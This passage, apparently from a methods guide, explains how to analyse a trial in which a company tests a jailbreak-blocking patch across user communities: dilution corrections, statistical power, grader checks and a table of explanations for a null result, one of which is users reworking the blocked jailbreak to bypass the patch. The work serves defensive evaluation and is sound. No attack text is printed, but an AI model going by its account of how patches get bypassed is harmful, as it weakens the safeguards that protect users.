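| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | −0.8 to 5.8 | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.8 | −1.3 to 8.8 | 10.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.5 | −2.5 to 17.5 | 12.3% |

The same trial is compatible with a patch that has a modest effect and with one that prevents more than half of all successful jailbreaks, and every interval includes zero.

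The last column helps check which values of γ are plausible. Dilution moves the two arms towards each other by equal amounts, so their average stays at 8.5%, and the rate with nobody patched is that average plus half of the global effect. If the company's logs showed a rate of 10% in the month before the trial, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points, a γ of 0.4 would look too high, unless jailbreaks became more popular during the trial. The upper end of the interval at γ = 0.4 would also imply a negative success rate with everyone patched. The logs could not distinguish between the other three values.

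If half of the patch's effect is direct, the company should divide by 1 − γ instead, which gives a range of only 1.7 to 2.5 points. It should report both ranges unless its cheaper tests have shown how much of the effect is direct.

The company should set the range of γ before the trial, so that nobody can pick the value that gives the most favourable result. *Evaluation of the impact of immediate versus WHO recommendations-guided antiretroviral therapy initiation*, which describes an HIV trial in South Africa, allowed in advance for 10% of people to have a partner from the opposite arm. The company can then check its range against what happens in the trial. *HIV Treatment as Prevention* advises researchers to collect data on partnerships between communities during such trials and suggests that genetic sequencing may help. In a patch trial, near-identical prompts could serve the same purpose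 as sequencing.

### Finding out why the trial found nothing

A non-significant difference is evidence against a patch only if the confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. Suppose the company would launch the patch for a benefit of 2 points and believes γ could be as high as 0.3. The upper end of the uncorrected interval then has to be below 0.8 points, because the correction divides by 0.4 and 0.8/0.4 = 2. Even if the measured difference were zero, this would take about 85 communities per arm. With 14 per arm, a null result usually can't rule out a benefit of 2 points.

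The company should check its grader first, because every other explanation depends on the grader's counts. It can do this by adding conversations with known correct grades to the material from both arms. If the grader misses half of the successful users in each arm, the measured rates fall from 10% and 7% to 5% and 3.5%, and power falls from 81% to 67%. Such errors can contribute to a null result but are unlikely to explain it alone.

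Comparing subgroups of communities will seldom show which explanation is right. If the company splits its 28 communities into well-insulated and well-connected halves, the standard error of the difference between the two estimated effects is about 2 points, twice that of the whole trial's estimate. Daily counts and the texts of successful jailbreaks are likely to be more informative. Several explanations may be true at once, so the company should check all of them.

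| Explanation | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| No effect | The grader works and jailbreaks took off in many communities, but the arms stayed equal from the first day, even where few ties cross, and the corrected interval excludes any worthwhile benefit |
| Diluted effect | Many first uses in each arm trace back to the other, and the control arm's success rate fell below that of similar unpatched communities with no ties to the trial |
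| Late measurement | The arms separated early and then converged as the control arm ran out of users who had not yet succeeded |
| Too few take-offs | Most communities in both arms had almost no successes, and one or two outbreaks account for most of the total |
| A bypass | The patched arm's rate fell at first and then rose, and most late successes used reworked versions of the blocked jailbreak |
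| Poor detection | The grader misjudges many of the conversations with known grades, or human reviewers find a clear difference between the arms that the grader missed |
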